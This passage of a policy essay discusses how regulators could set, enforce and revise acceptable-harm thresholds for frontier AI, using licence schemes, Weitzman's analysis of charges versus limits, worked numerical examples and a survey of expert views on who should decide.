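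In an AI version with invented numbers, each licence allows one harm. When companies are causing h harms, one more is worth £(12 − h) thousand to them and does £h thousand of damage. These amounts are equal at 6 harms, so the best limit is 6. The regulator knows the damage but not the companies' costs. It issues licences until the reported value of one more harm equals the damage, and pays that amount for each unused licence.

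| What companies report | Reported value of one more harm | Licences issued | Payment per unused licence | Market price of a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | £(12 − h) thousand | 6 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Costs too high | £(16 − h) thousand | 8 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Costs too low | £(8 − h) thousand | 4 | £4,000 | £8,000 |

If companies exaggerate their costs, the regulator issues more licences but also pays more for unused ones. Nobody will sell a licence for less than the regulator would pay, so the price rises to £8,000. If companies understate them, licences become scarce and the price also rises to £8,000. Companies have to buy the licences they use, so they do best by telling the truth. The scheme relies on the damage from each extra harm rising with the number of harms. If each extra harm always did £5,000 of damage, the regulator could charge £5,000 per harm without knowing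 the companies' costs.

Dasgupta and colleagues note that the scheme needs enough firms that none of them controls the price of licences, and that it becomes very cumbersome if one firm's pollution does more damage than another's. A firm also benefits from telling the truth only if it expects the others to do so. They propose a tax that removes this last problem. Each firm pays for the total damage plus all the other firms' reported costs, adjusted by an amount that its own report can't affect. Including its own costs, the firm then bears the cost to the whole of society, and it can't reduce that total by misleading the regulator. However, the government's receipts and payments generally won't balance.

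*A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2008) offers a solution for industries with few firms. The regulator auctions licences through sealed bids and returns part of the revenue to the bidders. The refunds make truthful bidding each firm's best strategy however many firms there are, even if they collude. This auction would suit frontier AI better than Kwerel's scheme, since there are only a few large developers.

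All these schemes need a regulator who can count the harm each company causes. That may be possible for some kinds of fraud, if investigators can trace the model a criminal used. For an AI takeover, licences would have to cover estimated risk instead. A company that no longer gained by exaggerating its costs could then still gain by understating its risk.

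## Writing and revising the rule

Once a regulator has a measured curve, a value for each harm and some protection against misreporting, it has to write a rule that developers can follow. The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as 5 harms per million requests. The regulator could instead charge developers for each expected harm and let them choose their own settings. Or it could set a ceiling and apply a marginal-cost test below it, as ALARP does.

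If everyone knew the true costs, a limit and a charge would lead to the same setting. In the running example, a useful request is worth 50p. A developer who keeps all that value and pays £5,000 per harm would choose a setting that causes 5 harms per million requests, the same as under a fixed limit of 5. The two rules give different results when the regulator has the costs wrong.

### Limits and charges

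Suppose useful requests are really worth £2 each, so loosening from 5 harms to 10 gains £8,000 per extra harm instead of £2,000. The developer stays at 5 under the fixed limit but moves to 10 under the charge. If every harm does £5,000 of damage, the charge gives the better result by £15,000 per million requests. But if each harm after the fifth did £15,000 of damage, perhaps because people had begun to distrust online payments, moving to 10 would do £75,000 of damage for a gain of £40,000, and the limit would be better.

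Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out the general rule. Near the best limit, suppose that the value of allowing one more harm falls by c with each extra harm, while the damage rises by b. The regulator's estimate of that value is wrong by an unknown amount θ, which averages zero and has variance σ². The average advantage of a charge over a limit is then

Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

A developer facing a charge loosens its safeguards until the value of one more harm equals the charge. An error of θ changes the number of harms by θ/c. This change gains θ²/c, minus (b + c)θ²/2c² because the value of each further harm falls and its damage rises. The net gain is θ²(c − b)/2c², and averaging over the possible errors replaces θ² with σ².

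Suppose c is £1,000 and the regulator's estimate has a standard deviation of £2,000. On average, the charge is better by £1,600 per million requests if b is £200, and the limit is better by £4,000 per million if b is £3,000. Greater uncertainty increases the difference between the two rules but doesn't change which is better.

Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a charge stabilises the marginal cost and lets the quantity vary, whereas a limit does the reverse. When damage rises steeply, letting the amount of harm vary is dangerous. When costs rise steeply, a slightly too strict limit can be very expensive, while under a charge the amount of harm changes only a little. Weitzman (1974) gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient in one sense, but too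 few planes might turn up.

Uncertainty about the damage affects the comparison only if it is related to uncertainty about the costs. For AI the two are probably related, because a more capable model may make both honest requests more valuable and crimes more harmful. A charge fixed in advance would then loosen the safeguards as each harm got worse. In the example with b at £200, if the damage per harm turns out £1,000 higher whenever the value is £2,000 higher, the charge's advantage of £1,600 becomes a disadvantage of £400.

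### Small harms and catastrophes

For common harms such as fraud, a single developer causes a small part of the worldwide total, so the damage from one more case barely depends on how many cases that developer causes. This favours a charge. Economists have made the same argument for a tax on carbon dioxide. Emissions over five or ten years are a tiny part of the total in the atmosphere, so the damage per ton is nearly constant over that time.

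A charge has practical drawbacks, though. Someone has to count the harms, and Weitzman notes that a charge is at a disadvantage when compliance with a standard is much easier to check. Inspectors at an open-pit mine can't easily measure the pollution seeping into the ground, but they can see which equipment the operator has installed. An AI regulator can similarly check for a filter more easily than it can trace a fraud to a particular model. The developer also responds only to its own gains. If it earns 10p of the 50p that a request is worth, a charge of £5,000 makes it tighten to 2 harms instead of 5.

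For catastrophes, whether a regulator should prefer a limit depends on what the regulator measures. In the earlier example of a weapons project with ten steps, the amateur's chance of completing the project rises very steeply with the share of the model's answers that are usable. Raising that share by one percentage point at each step adds 0.1 points to the chance of completion when the share is 60%, and 4.1 points when it is 90%. A regulator who controls the share of usable answers should therefore prefer a limit.

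Even if the regulator could measure the probability of catastrophe directly, a ceiling would make more sense than a charge. Weitzman's formula would favour a charge, because expected damage would be proportional to the probability, but the charge would be impractically large. At the $10 million per life that Jones used, a 1% risk of killing 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Even a one-in-a-million risk would cost $80 billion. A full charge would be close to a ban, and a charge that companies could afford would let them take the risk for a small fraction of the expected damage. Charging them after a catastrophe would be no use either.

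A regulator can also combine a charge with a limit on quantity. Weitzman points out that the combination should do better than either alone, since each is a special case of it. In the running example, the regulator could charge £5,000 per harm and forbid more than 10 harms per million requests. If requests turned out to be worth £6 each, the developer would want to switch off its safeguards, which would cause 20 harms per million, but the limit would hold it to 10.

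A regulator could let companies save unused allowances for later. A developer that caused 3 harms per million this year under a limit of 5 could then cause 7 next year. In Weitzman's two-period model, either a fixed charge or a fixed limit always does better than letting firms save allowances, even though the firms learn their future costs before the regulator does.

The marginal-cost test is a rough version of Weitzman's ideal instruction, a schedule that gives the right limit for every combination of costs and damage. He thought such schedules were infeasible because they are complicated, often only the producer knows its costs, and circumstances change before anyone can finish one. A short formula avoids the complexity but not the other two problems. However, Weitzman notes that the choice between limits and charges wouldn't matter if regulators could adjust them continually. The loss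 from a badly chosen rule lasts only until the next revision, so frequent reviews make the original choice less important.

### When a better model loosens the limit

Revising the rule can loosen it even when people are no more willing to accept harm. With each harm valued at £5,000 and no disproportion factor, the threshold in the running example depends on the value of a useful request.

| Value of a useful request | Threshold (harms per million requests) |
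|---|---|
| 6.25p to 25p | 2 |
| 25p to £1.25 | 5 |
| £1.25 to £5 | 10 |
| Above £5 | 20, with no safeguards at all |

If a better model raises the value of a request from 50p to £2, the threshold rises from 5 to 10. At a billion requests a year, that increase means 5,000 more victims annually.

The case for allowing this is that keeping the old limit now costs more. For every million requests, users would give up £40,000 of value to prevent £25,000 of damage. Some of that value might be better medical advice or faster research, so a strict limit could also leave people worse off in important ways. Keeping the limit at 5 implies that preventing a fraud is worth at least £8,000, while the regulator values it at £5,000.

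One argument against loosening the limit as AI becomes more valuable is that the extra victims may get none of the extra value. If AI keeps improving, the rule could also loosen until it required no safeguards, and it would do so for the most capable models, which may well be the most dangerous. A rule that can only tighten prevents this. Companies would also find it harder to lobby against, because they could no longer cite an impressive new product as a reason to relax the limit.

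Some of the drift may be a mistake, because a regulator who updates the value of a request should also update the value of a harm. If a better model also helps criminals steal four times as much from each victim, the damage rises to £20,000 per harm and the threshold stays at 5. For risks to life, the value of a harm should rise as people get richer, as it does in Jones's model. But the two values may not rise at the same rate.

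When a rule can only tighten, the regulator can't undo a tightening caused by measurement error. If each yearly review has a one-in-six chance of wrongly tightening the limit, the chance of at least one such mistake after ten reviews is 84%. Companies also have more reason to fight a stricter limit if they know it will be permanent.

A better rule would make the response depend on why the figures changed. A regulator should correct measurement errors in either direction. If requests have become more valuable, it could loosen the limit for harms that money can repair, provided the limit stays below the ceiling and the victims receive compensation. In the example, compensating the five extra victims would take £25,000 of the £40,000 gained. The limit for deaths and catastrophes should not loosen automatically when requests become more valuable. Legislators should have to vote to accept more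 risk in return for greater benefits. The ceiling should not depend on the value of requests, since its purpose is to limit risk however large the benefits are.

### When safeguards get cheaper

Cheaper safeguards, by contrast, lower the threshold. Suppose each request is still worth 50p, but a new filter makes it cheaper to tighten the limit from 5 harms to 2, cutting the cost per harm prevented from £10,000 to £4,000. That is less than the £5,000 at which each harm is valued, so the best limit is now 2.

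Under a fixed limit of 5, the developer has no reason to tighten. Under a charge, it tightens even if the regulator doesn't know the filter exists, because it gives up £12,000 of value and saves £15,000 in charges. Under a marginal-cost test, the developer loses £12,000 once the regulator finds out about the filter, so it has a reason to hide it. The regulator could remove that reason by paying £13,000 per million requests for the improvement, which is still less than the £15,000 of damage avoided. The payments would have to end eventually, because otherwise the developer would earn money from an old invention forever.

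A fall in the cost of safeguards can offset a rise in the value of requests. If the value of a request quadruples while the number of requests lost at each setting falls by three-quarters, every slope stays the same and the threshold remains at 5. Since the computing cost of Anthropic's filters fell more than twentyfold in about a year, there is no reason to assume that thresholds will generally loosen. But a regulator who reviews the value of AI every year and the cost of safeguards only every five years will loosen thresholds more often than it should.

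The regulator should give some notice before tightening the limit, because a developer may need months to install and test a new filter. It can shorten the notice period when the harm is severe. It should also check that the lower measured cost isn't a chance result before making every company meet a stricter limit.

### What the rule should record

If the rule states only a limit of 5 harms per million, a later reviewer can't tell whether the limit is out of date. The written rule should therefore include the figures behind it. For the running example, with some invented details, they might look like this.

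| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Units | Completed frauds per million requests; useful requests completed, at 50p each |
| Baselines | For harm, the tools criminals had in 2023; for value, the same model without safeguards |
| Curve | Tightening from 5 to 2 costs £10,000 per harm (range £8,400 to £12,400); loosening from 5 to 10 gains £2,000 per harm (range £1,700 to £2,400) |
| Value of a harm | £5,000, including distress and lost trust |
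| Disproportion factor | 1, because the value of a harm already includes the neglected losses |
| Ceiling | 10 per million |
| Threshold | 5 per million, and no more than 5,000 a year |
| Who measured | Testers whom the regulator chose and paid |
| Review triggers | A new model, a cheaper safeguard, a serious incident, or one year |

The yearly total matters because a limit per million requests allows more harm as people use the model more. If use doubled from a billion requests a year to two billion, that limit alone would allow 10,000 frauds a year instead of 5,000.

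The ranges are 95% intervals that assume 78 million test requests at each setting, and they account only for random variation in the count of rare harms. A reviewer can recalculate the threshold at both ends of each range. Here it stays at 5, because the £5,000 cut-off is well above £2,400 and well below £8,400. With a disproportion factor of 2, the cut-off would be £10,000, which is inside the range for tightening. The measurements would then be too imprecise to determine whether the limit should be 5 or 2, so the rule should specify in advance which applies. ALARP puts the burden of proof on the company, so the limit would be 2.

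The reviewer should also retest the threshold and the settings next to it on new requests, and give a separate team a few weeks to improve the stricter setting in case the developer tuned it poorly.

Investigators also need to check harm in real use, allowing for chance. If they examine a million requests under a limit of 5 frauds per million and find 8, the developer may still be complying, since a true rate of 5 would produce 8 or more about 13% of the time. If they examine 20 million and find 130 instead of the expected 100, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

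When a review changes the threshold, the regulator should publish the threshold that each changed input would have produced on its own. Readers could then see whether a move from 5 to 10 came from better measurements, a higher value for requests or a lower value for victims' losses. Otherwise, a regulator could present a decision to accept more harm as a routine update.

Nuclear regulators already use similar review triggers. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes how American operators must update their safety analyses when new information appears and apply to extend their licences, while British operators must revise their safety cases after significant changes to a plant. AI experts broadly support such reviews. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly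 agree), though not all rated every statement. Average agreement was 1.41 for checking at regular intervals whether a system exceeds a threshold, and 1.30 for checking every new version.

The rule must also specify what happens when a model exceeds the limit. The experts strongly agreed that the company should examine the model further before deploying it (1.49). On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that risk estimates are too unreliable for an automatic ban (0.00). For fraud, a sensible rule might give the company a short time to retest. For a catastrophe, waiting for better evidence could be much more dangerous, so the company should keep the model switched off while it retests.

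### Who decides

The curve can be measured, but someone has to choose the value of a harm, the disproportion factor and the ceiling. In Britain, nobody has done so for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It also notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will act when their own safety assessments differ from the public ones.

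Twelve days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham sets out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. None of them sets an acceptable level of harm. Independent verification would still help with the measurements, especially if the experts worked inside the companies, as Burnham suggested they might. Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence, so a written rule should also settle in advance what evaluators may publish.

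A government decision would be normal in other dangerous industries. Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. Governments often adopt such rules late. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several had failed.

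The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in the autumn of 2024 were less keen on leaving the decision to governments alone.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

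The objection to companies is understandable, since the experts also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They gave only moderate support to basing risk thresholds on cost-benefit analysis (0.59), about as much as they gave to using expert opinion or limits from other industries. They gave more support to applying ALARP between an unacceptable and a broadly acceptable level of risk (0.90). The survey is limited as evidence because many participants came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. It also predates the 2026 break-ins by AI models, which may have changed some minds.

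The committee and the experts disagree less than they seem to. A panel can hear from the people most exposed to a harm and recommend how much weight to give it, while ministers make the decision and answer for it. But panel members may know little about AI, and the companies will usually be better prepared than anyone else involved.

It also matters which part of government controls which figure. In Weitzman's example, an executive agency sets charges while the legislature sets limits. The charges would be more flexible, but the agency might be more likely to give in to special interests. An AI law could similarly have Parliament set the ceiling and the value of a harm, while a regulator updates the curve and recalculates the threshold beneath the ceiling. The regulator could then respond to a new filter within weeks, but could not lower the value of a harm on its own.

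No single government can set the rule for everyone. The Commons committee observes that American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the earlier theory to several governments whose pollution affects each other. If their uncertainties are independent, each government's best choice between a charge and a limit still depends on the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost curves.

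That helps a government choose the form of its rule, but the government may still set the rule too loosely for people in other countries. Suppose a country gets all the value from the model in the running example, while four in five fraud victims live abroad. If its government counts only the damage to its own citizens, the average harm costs it £1,000 instead of £5,000, and its threshold rises from 5 to 10.
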